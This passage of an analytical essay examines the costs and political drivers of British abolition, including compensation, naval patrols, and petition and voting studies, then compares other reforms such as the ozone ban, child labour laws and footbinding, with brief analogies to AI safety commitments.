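| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 | Actual spending |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 | Actual spending |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 | Partly observed, partly hypothetical |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Hypothetical |
| Lost slave trading, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Hypothetical |
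| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Hypothetical |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Hypothetical |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 | Hypothetical |
| Total as printed | 1.78 | |

The eight items add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The 0.17 difference is exactly the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape seem to have left that item out of the total. They may have done so to avoid counting the same sales twice, since British merchants sold goods in West Africa largely to pay for captives, and "supplies to slave traders" could already include those sales. It may equally have been a mistake. The notes don't settle this, because the only source under the table is "Kaufmann and Pape 1999", which does not appear in the article's own list of references. Either total is close to the "nearly 2 percent" in their introduction.

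The navy accounted for the smallest part of the cost of abolition, though people often attribute the whole cost to it. The historian Alan Lester found this error among campaigners for a memorial in Portsmouth to the West Africa Squadron, who said that the squadron had taken half the naval budget and 2 per cent of the country's GDP. The squadron cost at most 0.05 per cent of GDP, since that figure also covers diplomats and courts.

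The largest item was lost slave trading, and estimating it requires a guess about how much business British slavers would have done if Parliament had let them continue. The historian Howard Temperley, quoted by The Victorian Web, thought that Britain could have dominated the trade and outproduced Cuba and Brazil. Even if he was right, Britain lost less than the value of the trade, because merchants could send their ships and money elsewhere. The loss was only the difference between what they would have earned from slaving and what they earned instead. Rönnbäck, Daudin and colleagues (2026), in *Benefitting from brutality?*, call the profitability of slaving one of the most contentious issues in the study of the trade, and have pooled voyage accounts from a hundred years to address it.

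Some of the business also survived the ban. According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, British merchants went on supplying Latin American slave traders with ships and with goods to exchange for captives. Kaufmann and Pape themselves mention British subjects who kept trading slaves under foreign flags. Both practices reduced what the ban cost British business, though the abolitionists wanted to stop them.

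Three of the items depend on the size of the sugar colonies. If the colonies had kept growing, their planters would have bought more British goods, British ships would have carried more sugar and the government would have collected more duty on it. Together these items come to 0.85 per cent, nearly half the printed total. A supporter of Williams would put them close to zero, arguing that the colonies were going to stagnate anyway.

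The cost of higher sugar prices is easier to measure. From 1835 to 1846 the duties that kept out foreign sugar cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year, or at least £55 million in all. That is nearly three times the £20 million that Parliament paid the slave owners. If £20 million averages 0.09 per cent of national income, £55 million averages about 0.25 per cent, so the duties could account for the entire item for higher sugar prices. But Britain had protected colonial sugar long before anyone campaigned against slavery. In the 1840s both abolitionists and planters who wanted high prices helped to keep the duties, so it is debatable how much of the cost to attribute to abolition.

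Without the five purely hypothetical items, the estimate falls to 0.38 per cent, and without sugar prices as well it falls to 0.14 per cent, which is what the government spent. Kaufmann and Pape compare the campaign with modern development aid. Between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national output in aid that the recipients could spend as they liked, and Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81 per cent. On the full estimate, abolition cost Britain more than twice the share that Norway gave, but the government's spending alone was below the donors' average. Abolition's reputation as the most expensive moral effort in modern history therefore depends largely on counting income that Britain never received.

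Leaving that income out altogether would also be a mistake. A country that refuses a profitable trade is poorer for it, even if the loss never appears in a budget, and the success of the Cuban and Brazilian planters shows that there were profits to be made. The true cost was very probably above 0.14 per cent and, because merchants invested their capital elsewhere, probably well below 1.78 per cent. Britain lost on balance anywhere in that range, so abolition still counts as a costly reform, though a much less exceptional one if the figure was near the bottom.

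The estimate also leaves out losses that can't be measured in money. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, most of them from disease. In proportion to population, that would be about 55,000 deaths in the United States at the time Kaufmann and Pape were writing. Britain's searches of foreign ships caused war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853. They also angered the French public so much that Britain had to suspend its search agreement with France in 1845. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this quarrel pushed Britain towards Russia, which encouraged the tsar to take the risks that led to the Crimean War. The war had too many other causes to attribute it to abolition, but ministers plainly accepted some danger to national security.

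### The £20 million

Kaufmann and Pape describe the planters who shared the compensation as mostly absentee landlords living in England. Many owed money to British merchants who held mortgages on their estates. Much of the £20 million therefore went from British taxpayers to other people in Britain, so the compensation cost the country as a whole much less than £20 million.

The payment was still a huge sum. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts it at about 5 per cent of GDP, and estimates that a payment of the same relative size today would be about $170 billion. But it was about 40 per cent of the budget, because the government then spent only around an eighth of national income. Britain already had a national debt of £800 million, more than twice its yearly output, and both members of Parliament and popular agitators were calling for lower taxes. The payment was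 projected to require raising every tax by 4 per cent for ten years. The government borrowed the money and finished repaying it in 2015.

Wilberforce, who was dying as the bill went through, thanked God that "England is willing to give twenty millions sterling for the abolition of slavery". Marginal Revolution similarly describes the payment as a sign of sincere moral principle and the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. But most abolitionists, both leaders and ordinary supporters, had opposed compensating slave owners because they did not accept that one person could own another. Working-class radicals objected to their taxes going to rich planters.

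Compensation reflected Parliament's concern for property more than the slaveholders' own power. By 1833 the West India interest had only between twelve and nineteen dependable votes in the Commons. But the upper-class majority, including most Whigs, supported compensation because they feared that if Parliament could confiscate slaves without payment, it might one day confiscate land.

The payment is still some evidence of commitment to ending slavery. Members who cared only about property and taxes could have left slavery alone, which would have required neither confiscation nor a loan. Parliament instead decided to spend 5 per cent of GDP, either because members wanted slavery to end or because their voters did, though the payment alone doesn't show which.

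### Sixty years of patrols

The naval campaign is a better test of motive than emancipation because Parliament could have ended it at any time and saved money immediately. *The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, examines why Parliament continued it. The paper uses newly assembled archival data to track the size of the patrols, their effect on the slave trade and the votes in Parliament on whether to withdraw them.

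According to Marginal Revolution's summary of their findings, the patrols started small and peaked in the late 1840s and early 1850s, when they used over 14 per cent of the navy's fleet. The historian David Eltis, whom Lester quotes, estimated that they used about 15 per cent of warships in commission and nearly 10 per cent of naval manpower in the mid-1840s. Kaufmann and Pape count fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. The navy kept ships there, including then-advanced steamships, through the Opium Wars and the Crimean War, although Eltis found that it reduced their number when it needed them elsewhere.

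The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Martinez, in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, counts almost 80,000 people freed by courts that Britain set up with other countries by treaty. Lester disputes the word "freed", because British officials decided what happened to these people next. The 1807 Act let officials enlist them in the armed forces or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years.

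Gwee and Tan conclude that the patrols were at best modestly successful at reducing the trade. Slavers carried about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, fourteen times as many as the navy rescued in the whole campaign. British demand for sugar also undermined the patrols. After Parliament opened the British market to slave-grown sugar in 1846, planters in Brazil and Cuba wanted more labour, and by the end of the decade traders were shipping more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa.

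The largest fall in the slave trade came when Brazil closed its market. By the middle of the century, nearly 80 per cent of slaving voyages across the Atlantic sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. Brazil had banned the trade around 1830 but did little to enforce the ban. In 1845 it declared that its treaty with Britain had lapsed, and Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act, under which British warships seized Brazilian slave ships and took them before British courts. *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) calls such measures high-handed and describes the concern of Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, for at least a façade of legality. In September 1850, three months after the navy began its attacks in Brazilian harbours, Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time enforced it.

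Historians disagree about how much credit Britain deserves for ending the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80 per cent of the trade's elimination to direct British efforts, which they also credit for Brazil's decision to end it. Eltis thought that naval suppression did very little, and that the patrols became effective only when Brazil and Cuba withdrew from the trade. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative credits Brazilian reformers, helped by a British blockade of Rio de Janeiro. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because decades of chasing ships off Africa achieved little, while a few months of force in Brazilian harbours helped people in Brazil who already wanted to end the trade. Britain could probably have achieved the same result for less money by attacking Brazil earlier, though at a greater risk of war.

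The slow progress gave opponents of the patrols a strong case. Their leader in the Commons, William Hutt, chaired an inquiry into whether the patrols worked, and in 1850 he proposed withdrawing them. The House voted him down, a few months before Brazil gave in to pressure to end its slave trade. Defenders of the patrols argued that Britain had tied its reputation to the cause for so long that giving up would humiliate the country.

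Gwee and Tan analysed the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the dominant factor in how members voted. In Marginal Revolution's reading, members kept paying for the patrols because they opposed the slave trade on principle. The finding counts against an explanation based on commercial interest, especially since Britain got no direct economic benefit from the patrols. It is weaker evidence against the view that political pressure decided the matter. By 1850 Dissenters had been an important part of the electorate for eighteen years. A member who owed his seat to them would very likely have opposed the slave trade on principle, but he would also have had good reason to worry about the next election if he voted to end the patrols.

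## Who supported abolition, and what they stood to gain

Abolition could cost Britain a great deal while costing many of its supporters very little. Kaufmann and Pape's estimate is a national total, and much of it was lost by slave traders, planters and shipowners. A manufacturer who petitioned against slavery may have been asking mostly other people to pay. Many campaigners made their living from industry, and historians have argued for fifty years about whether this helps explain why they campaigned.

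### Davis on wage labour and Haskell on markets

In *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975), the American historian David Brion Davis noticed that Quakers and other Dissenters were prominent both in early industry and in the movement against the slave trade. Factory owners needed workers who would accept long hours and strict discipline. Davis argued that once reformers had singled out slavery as the great offence against freedom, any worker whom nobody owned looked free by comparison. Sinha's *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism* summarises his claim as saying that antislavery indirectly legitimised wage work and early capitalism. The Nation's *Slavery in the Modern World* stresses that Davis was not describing a capitalist plot. An employer could sincerely pity Africans while overlooking the misery in his own mill. Davis described how Josiah Wedgwood, who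 made the campaign's medallions, ran his pottery autocratically.

Thomas Haskell replied in 1985 that Davis had picked the wrong feature of capitalism. Haskell pointed instead to the spread of markets, because trading with strangers taught people new habits of mind. A merchant had to keep promises, work out the distant consequences of his decisions and trust that he could bring about results far away. People who had learned to think this way in business could apply it to suffering, and begin to feel responsible for harm that earlier generations had only regretted. William Fox reasoned this way when he calculated how much sugar a family must give up to save one African. *The Antislavery Debate*, by Bender, Ashworth and colleagues (1992), collects the main essays from this dispute.

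Davis's and Haskell's explanations predict different supporters. If Davis was right, abolitionists should have been most common among employers, especially those having trouble with their workers, and should have cared little about factory conditions. If Haskell was right, they should have been most common among long-distance traders, whether or not they employed anyone. They should also have cared about any suffering they knew how to relieve, including that of factory workers.

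*Beyond and against capitalism* (Stamatov, 2014) presents evidence against both predictions. Industrialists in France at the time of the British campaign, and in Catalonia in the late nineteenth century, sided with the defenders of slavery. They employed wage labour too, so Davis's mechanism cannot be enough alone. Stamatov's evidence against Haskell is the behaviour of British slave traders. After 1750 anyone could invest in an African voyage, and the merchants who did so ran some of the most complex businesses of their day. Stamatov writes that none of them joined the abolitionists. They never even acknowledged the captives' suffering in their frequent public quarrels over how to organise the trade.

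Slave traders are a harsh test of Haskell's idea, because they had more reason than anyone not to notice suffering. Merchants in other trades would be a fairer test. Stamatov makes the stronger objection that pity for slaves didn't have to lead to abolition. People who felt responsible for distant suffering could have asked Parliament to regulate the slave trade instead, as several reformers proposed. Charles James Fox told the Commons in 1789 that this would amount to "regulation of robbery and restriction of murder". Stamatov credits the organisers with turning abolition from an outlandish demand into common sense, partly by telling Britons that God would punish a sinful nation, an argument that anyone who knew the Bible could follow. He also suspects that many people signed petitions because their neighbours were signing.

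Another difficulty for Davis's mechanism is that campaigners against "factory slavery" in Yorkshire later borrowed the abolitionists' language and methods. Condemning slavery may have made factories look better to some people, but it also gave the factories' critics a way to attack them.

### Figueroa and Fouka's model

The political scientists Figueroa and Fouka (2023) tried to settle part of this argument with data in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*. They propose that a group will campaign against an established practice when the group has reforming values, a small stake in the practice and enough power to make a difference. Their study is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and does not appear to have been published in a journal.

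In their model, a group joins the campaign against slavery if

v > s + c / (p₁ − p₀)

Here v is how much the group values ending slavery, s is the income from slavery that it would lose, and c is the cost of campaigning. The chance that the campaign succeeds is p₁ if the group joins and p₀ if it stays out, so p₁ − p₀ measures the group's power. For a weak group, p₁ − p₀ is close to zero, which makes the right-hand side very large. Such a group stays out even if it hates slavery, unless campaigning costs it almost nothing.

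Figueroa and Fouka assume that power grows with income and that campaigning gets easier as more people do it, so in their model groups join the campaign in sequence. Quakers move first because they value reform so highly. Manufacturers join once industry makes them richer, and so more powerful, without giving them any more income from slavery. Their support makes success more likely and campaigning easier, which brings in shopkeepers, artisans and professionals who share their values but could not have achieved much alone. Planters never join because they would lose too much, and most of the landed aristocracy stays out because it puts little value on reform.

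The model's sequence matches the history, but Figueroa and Fouka designed it to, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. The test is whether places that industrialised petitioned more for abolition, and whether industrialists took a leading part.

One of the facts the model is meant to explain is also doubtful. Figueroa and Fouka describe participation as accelerating up to 1833, and the number of petitions did accelerate. But they also report that a fifth of British adults signed in 1814 and a fifth in 1833, though industry had grown a great deal in between. Industrial growth may have spread the campaign to more places without making the average adult more likely to sign.

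### Petitions from industrial parishes

Figueroa and Fouka collected 12,124 petitions against the slave trade or slavery from the journals of the House of Commons, and matched each to one of 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly record of local industry exists for the period, so they used two substitutes. The first combined the share of a parish's land that lay over coal with the growth of national coal consumption. The second combined the number of fifteenth-century water mills in the parish with the growth of national industrial output. Water powered most early textile machinery, and places with old mills had people who knew how to build them.

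This method tests whether petitions increased more in parishes with coal or mills than in others as British industry grew. Because it compares each parish with itself over time, a parish that had always been unusually pious or quarrelsome would not distort the result.

Over the whole period, abolition petitions rose about 19 per cent more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none. They rose 21 per cent more in parishes with ten old mills, the maximum, than in those with none. When Figueroa and Fouka allowed for terrain, soil, and distance from London, ports and rivers, the coal estimate shrank by about a third and the mill estimate by a fifth, but both remained well beyond what chance would produce. Also allowing for the number of Quaker meeting houses made almost no difference.

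Parishes with medieval mills may have differed from others in ways that nobody recorded, so Figueroa and Fouka used geography alone to predict where mills should have been. A good site needs plenty of water and a steep drop. This method gave an estimate fifteen to twenty times larger than the one based on recorded mills. They suggest several reasons, including errors in the medieval records and the possibility that industry grew most at the best natural sites. But with such a large gap, hilly, well-watered parishes could also have petitioned more for some other reason. Religion is an obvious candidate, because Methodists and Baptists were central to the later campaigns and Figueroa and Fouka did not count their chapels. The chapels may have been one of the ways industry increased petitioning, but if they came before industry, Figueroa and Fouka have attributed some of the chapels' effect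 to industry.

Industrialising parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities. They did not send more petitions in favour of slavery, which suggests that having more people and more public meetings does not fully explain their additional petitions. Across 12,421 newspaper articles that mentioned slavery, those from industrial districts gave more space to religious and humanitarian arguments and less to slaves as property, although the papers there were no more liberal in their politics than papers elsewhere.

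The petition figures help explain where petitions came from. Because they cover only years with a national campaign, they cannot explain why the campaigns began in 1787, collapsed in the 1790s and revived in 1823.

### The Manchester petition of 1806

A parish might have petitioned because its manufacturers supported abolition or because its weavers did. To find out who signed, Figueroa and Fouka used one of the few surviving petitions, which Manchester sent to the House of Lords in 1806. Most of those sent to the Commons were lost in a fire at Westminster in 1834. Clarkson had encouraged the Manchester petition as an answer to one from opponents of abolition, and 2,348 people signed it.

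Family historians in Manchester had already looked up the names in trade directories and found occupations for 281 of them. Of these, 43 were manufacturers, 42 were textile workers such as weavers and dyers, and 23 were merchants. On these figures, nearly 8 per cent of the town's manufacturers signed, compared with about 0.5 per cent of its textile workers, who were far more numerous.

Manufacturers also signed earlier. People had to go to the inns, shops and churches where organisers left petitions, so an early signature may be a sign of enthusiasm. On average, manufacturers signed on the third sheet of the roll and people in other known occupations on the fifth. The sheets may not be in their original order, but manufacturers also signed nearer the top within a single sheet.

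This evidence is suggestive at best. We don't know the occupations of seven in eight signatories, and directories were more likely to list a factory owner than a weaver. Organisers may have asked leading citizens to sign first to impress everyone else. Merchants signed almost as early as manufacturers, and the small difference between them could be due to chance, so we can't use the petition to choose between Davis's explanation, which centres on employers, and Haskell's, which centres on traders.

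In *The Signatures of Social Structure*, Makovi (2019) studied petitioning in Manchester and found that gathering places mattered even after accounting for occupation, family and congregation. The important ones had been involved in the movement before, or had lodged travelling merchants from towns that had already petitioned successfully. A manufacturer might therefore have signed early because he drank at one of these places. On her account, industry helped abolition more by bringing people together and connecting towns than by creating a new class with its own outlook. Figueroa and Fouka's parish results are compatible with either explanation.

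The manufacturers' own trade suggests that their economic stake mattered. Of those who signed in 1806, 72 per cent were in textiles. The West Indies supplied little of their cotton, so they could attack slavery there without endangering their supplies. Lancashire's mills, however, went on buying cotton grown by American slaves until the Civil War. The manufacturers held the same values when they bought American cotton, but acting on them would have put their supplies at risk.

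### The parliamentary votes of 1833

When Parliament debated emancipation in 1833, abolitionists wanted a short apprenticeship and little compensation for owners. Figueroa and Fouka counted a member as antislavery if he voted that way at least once, and about 38 per cent of the members in their data did. They compared members by occupation and rank. The voting figures below adjust for party, religion, education, constituency and personal slave ownership.

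| Group of members | Share linked to slave ownership | Difference in antislavery voting | Universalist language in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | 4% | +27 points | More |
| Merchants | 30% | −2 points | No clear difference |
| Gentry | 15% | −1 point | No clear difference |
| Nobility | 7–8% | −11 points | Less |
| Slave owners | All | −21 points | No clear difference |

Only the figures for industrialists and slave owners are statistically significant, though the figure for nobles is close. Merchants were no more abolitionist than anyone else, even after Figueroa and Fouka accounted for the many merchants who owned slaves. This is evidence against Haskell's argument, because members who traded for a living should have had the habits of mind he described.

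The 27-point difference for industrialists is uncertain because there were only 25 of them, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 44 points. Only one of the 25 had a link to slave ownership, compared with just under 10 per cent of other members, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in so small a group. A 27-point difference among 25 members amounts to about seven votes in a House of 658, so if manufacturers brought about abolition, they did it mostly from outside Parliament.

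Slave ownership also captures only part of what people stood to lose. Manufacturers sold goods to the West Indies and to traders in Africa, and lost exports make up a large part of Kaufmann and Pape's estimate. In 1789 petitioners from Manchester and Liverpool defended the slave trade by arguing that local craftsmen depended on it. Some manufacturers who supported abolition therefore gave up sales, although they could look for other customers more easily than a planter could replace a plantation.

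Figueroa and Fouka measured values in speeches by counting words that modern psychologists associate with preventing harm and treating people fairly, which they call universalist values, and subtracting words associated with loyalty and respect for authority. Industrialists scored higher than other members, even in debates unrelated to slavery. Slave owners scored about the same as everyone else, which fits poorly with the theory that people adopt whatever values suit their income.

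But the difference between industrialists and other members was tiny. When Figueroa and Fouka compared speeches within the same debate, it shrank by about half and could have been due to chance. Their word list dates from 2009, so it may not fit the language of the 1830s. "Protect" was among the words most typical of industrialists, but a manufacturer who used it might have been talking about tariffs. Protestant Dissenters, whose churches had done much for the campaign, scored no higher than other members. Either the few Dissenters in the House were unusual, or the measure misses much of what turned people against slavery.

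Figueroa and Fouka also tested whether industrialists expected to profit from abolition. Williams thought manufacturers attacked slavery because they wanted to break the planters' sugar monopoly. If so, members who favoured free trade should have been more likely to vote against slavery, and accounting for members' views on trade should have explained much of the industrialists' voting. About 24 per cent of industrialists supported free trade, against 8 per cent of other members. But free-traders were not clearly more likely to vote against slavery, and accounting for views on trade moved the industrialists' figure only from 27.1 points to 26.6. This is fairly good evidence against Williams's explanation in 1833. It would be stronger if Figueroa and Fouka had taken the views on trade from votes rather than from short biographies, which may not have mentioned the subject.

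Industrialists from districts with labour unrest were not the keenest abolitionists, which is evidence against the idea that factory owners used abolition to distract their workers. Davis's own claim was subtler, since he thought the benefit to employers was unintended, and Figueroa and Fouka say they cannot test it. They find that employers led support for abolition and merchants did not, as Davis would have predicted, but this would also be true if manufacturers had more liberal values and less to lose.

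The industrialists do not seem to have been trying to win votes either. They were no more likely than other members to have pledged support for abolition before the 1832 election, and they voted much the same way whether or not they had faced an opponent in it.

### Slave owners who wanted to be paid

Some of the people with the largest stake in slavery may also have come to favour abolition. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024), an unfinished draft, argues that revolts made slaves a worse investment. After a large revolt in Jamaica, the price of slaves fell, exports dropped and the colony spent more on soldiers and police. Owners in Britain could not easily sell, because few people there wanted Caribbean property and, from the 1820s, the law almost completely prevented sales of slaves between colonies. Compensation from the Treasury gave these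 owners another way to get money for their slaves.

Leon-Ablan's findings are consistent with this reasoning. In a sample of 192 borough constituencies, members were more favourable to abolition when more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had revolted. He estimates that the revolts account for between 37 and 43 votes, compared with about seven explained by industrialists' distinctive views. Most of the members concerned had not pledged to support abolition. He infers that slave owners elected men outside the movement and then pressed them for a bill on generous terms.

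This and Figueroa and Fouka's finding that slave-owning members opposed the abolitionists can both be true, because those members' votes concerned how much to pay owners and how long to keep apprentices at work. An owner could want slavery to end and still vote for the largest possible payment. By July 1833 the principle of emancipation was no longer in dispute, and the bill passed its second reading unopposed.

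If Leon-Ablan is right that owners were asking to be bought out of a failing investment, the £20 million gave them a reason to support the bill as well as overcoming their resistance. But the revolts probably also changed minds in other ways. Towns with many slave owners may have had more newspaper readers and more people with relatives in the colonies, who would have heard about the reprisals as well as the falling prices. Leon-Ablan considers and rejects such alternatives, though his draft is incomplete.

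### Economic change that shifts power

Figueroa and Fouka's evidence supports the idea that economic change can end a practice by shifting power, even while the practice remains profitable. New industries need only enrich people who dislike slavery, don't earn their living from it, and can use their money to gain influence.

Moral argument still matters in this account. Wealth alone did not turn manufacturers against slavery, since French and Catalan industrialists grew rich and defended it. British manufacturers took up a case that Quakers had spent a century developing. Politics mattered too, because many industrial towns had no members of Parliament of their own until the Reform Act of 1832 gave them seats.

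For the same reason, the account fits 1833 better than 1807. Landowners still dominated the Parliament that banned the slave trade. Only four industrialists spoke on the subject in 1806 and 1807, and three of them supported abolition. The fourth, the cotton spinner Sir Robert Peel (father of the later prime minister), opposed it because he thought his industry needed the slave trade. Industrial wealth may have helped pay for the campaign by then, but it had not yet changed who voted on the bill.

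The theory would be easier to test if we knew where a rising group's values come from. Figueroa and Fouka admit they don't know why British industrialists were more universalist than other people. Without an answer, a historian can explain any outcome afterwards by saying the newly powerful group had the right or wrong values. A forecaster would have to measure the group's values and its stake in the old practice before the reform is decided.

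Britain's fastest-growing industry could do without Caribbean slavery, so its growth strengthened people who had little to lose from abolition. The companies gaining wealth and influence from AI, however, are the ones that costly safety and welfare commitments would bind. If economic change changes norms by shifting power, the growth of AI will by default strengthen the side with the most to lose from such commitments, whatever its leaders believe.

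## Other reforms: ozone, child labour, footbinding, hens and landmines

Companies sometimes stop fighting a reform that threatens their business. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of limiting them worldwide, partly because it expected to sell their replacements. Barnett and colleagues argue that people find restraint easy when they have a cheap substitute, a new product or method that lets them give up a condemned practice at little cost. If cost is the deciding factor, norms should spread after a practice becomes cheap to give up, and weaken when giving it up becomes expensive again. The histories of ozone, child labour, footbinding, caged hens and landmines only partly support this prediction.

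### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap and non-toxic, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait for the results, and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a significant threat.

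Companies that sold to consumers acted first. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would take CFCs out of its aerosols. Other large brands followed, and federal agencies then proposed to end all nonessential use in spray cans, where other propellants could be used. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements, but all of them were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s new scientific reports cut the estimate of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to add more rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more.

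In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont's scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumptions, and its managers expected strict American regulation. That September the company endorsed an international limit. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a limit also served its commercial interests. CFCs had become a commodity with thin margins, and their price after inflation had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few other companies had the skill to make them. Refrigerant is such a small part of the cost of a refrigerator that buyers would hardly notice the increase. But nobody would pay the higher price while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

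In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The company still had no replacement to sell for refrigerators. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that its best candidate, a compound called 134a, needed at least five more years of safety tests. ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* reports that DuPont filed 20 patents by the end of 1989 and launched its first products in 1991. By then governments had agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

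The commitment therefore came before the substitute was on sale, but after chemists had good reason to think they could make one. Research stopped when there was no rule to prompt it, but DuPont would probably have kept opposing a rule if the research hadn't been done. The company was still telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace. It also gained less from the change than it had hoped, because electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for its product, and Congress taxed its windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes.

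The norm has held. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the Protocol with halting 99 per cent of world production of these chemicals. The clearest test came that year, when the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had found the old chemical cheaper. Emissions fell after the authorities cracked down.

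However, the countries that paid for ozone protection were protecting their own citizens rather than making a costly moral reform. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans benefits worth more than a hundred times its cost, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Most AI safety rules would also protect the citizens of the countries that pay for them.

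### Child labour

About 18 per cent of American children aged 10 to 15 had jobs in 1900, and about 5 per cent in 1930. Between those years, reformers campaigned hard against child labour. According to History.com's *Child Labor*, the National Child Labor Committee, founded in 1904, sent experts and photographers into workplaces, mailed out pamphlets and lobbied state legislatures. By 1910, 43 states had laws on the ages and hours at which children could work in manufacturing.

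Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, tested whether state minimum-age laws caused the decline in child labour. A minimum age of 14 bars 13-year-olds from factory work but not 14-year-olds. If the laws worked, employment should have fallen more among 13-year-olds than among 14-year-olds in states that adopted this limit, and the difference should have been larger than in states without it. Comparing the two ages rules out causes that affected all children in a state, such as rising wages, while comparing states rules out causes that affected 13-year-olds everywhere. Moehling found that the laws had contributed little to the decline.

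Her method would miss an effect that changed employment equally at both ages. If the campaign's photographs persuaded parents to keep 14-year-olds at school too, or made employers wary of hiring anyone who looked young, the gap between the ages would not have changed. The result is therefore good evidence that the statutes did little, but weaker evidence about the campaign's effect.

In Britain, too, child labour may have begun to decline before any enforceable law limited it. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) quotes the economic historians Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, who found that the number of working children peaked in the 1830s and dated the first enforceable law to 1847. But Parliament had already appointed factory inspectors in 1833, which makes the sequence less clear.

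*The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005), by the economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti, offers an explanation for why child labour was banned even if it was already fading. In their model, a ban raises the wages of unskilled adults, who no longer compete with children for jobs, but working families lose whatever their own children earn. Parents with several children in the mill therefore lose more than they gain, while parents whose children are at school get the higher wages without losing any income.

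Workers' opinion of a child labour ban therefore depends on choices they made years earlier about how many children to have and whether to educate them. When new technology raises the pay of educated workers, young couples have fewer children and keep them in school. Eventually there are enough of these families to pass a ban. Once it passes, other families have less reason to raise many children, so support for the ban grows. Two countries with the same technology can remain different, one with child labour and the other without, because parents in each make choices about family size and schooling that give them a reason to support the existing policy.

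Doepke and Zilibotti built the model to fit this history, so the fit proves little. But the model does explain why trade unions were prominent among the reformers and why the poorest regions held out longest, which an account based on conscience does not. Schuman (2017), in *History of child labor in the United States*, describes how Southern states resisted and how opponents there denied the problem or praised the value of work for children. Reformers turned to Congress, but the Supreme Court struck down two federal laws, and too few states ratified a constitutional amendment that Congress approved in 1924. Lasting federal limits came only in 1938, when relatively few children were still at work and millions of adults were unemployed.

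The norm later loosened a little when labour became scarce. Arkansas, Iowa, New Hampshire and New Jersey weakened their protections in 2022 and 2023, according to Bunk's *The Forgotten History of the Child Labor Amendment*, and a policy group in Alabama recommended doing the same to relieve a shortage of workers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Get a job* notes that both Republican-run and Democratic-run states made such changes. Most of the changes affect teenagers' hours, permits and types of work. Nobody proposes letting ten-year-olds work in mills again, and few families now depend on what a ten-year-old could earn.

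### Footbinding

For centuries many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet with cloth, breaking the toes and arch to keep the foot small. In some places the practice then collapsed within about a generation. In Ding county, south of Beijing, a survey found that the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and practically zero in 1919.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie used these figures in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) to argue that footbinding was a convention, a practice that each family follows because the others do. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. Even parents who hated the practice continued it, because a family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's marriage prospects. Mackie compared them to a theatre audience in the habit of standing, where anyone who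 sits down alone sees nothing, even though everyone would see just as well if they all sat.

Families could escape footbinding if enough of them gave it up at once. In 1874 a missionary in Xiamen founded the first of many societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Mackie's account the second promise mattered most, because it guaranteed husbands for the unbound daughters. Once a group was large enough for its members' children to marry each other, other families could join without hurting their daughters' marriage prospects, and nobody had a reason to return to footbinding.

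Pledges can end a bad convention such as footbinding far more easily than they can end a commercial race. A family that broke its pledge after the custom had changed would have hurt its daughter for nothing, whereas a company that breaks an agreement to slow down can still gain customers.

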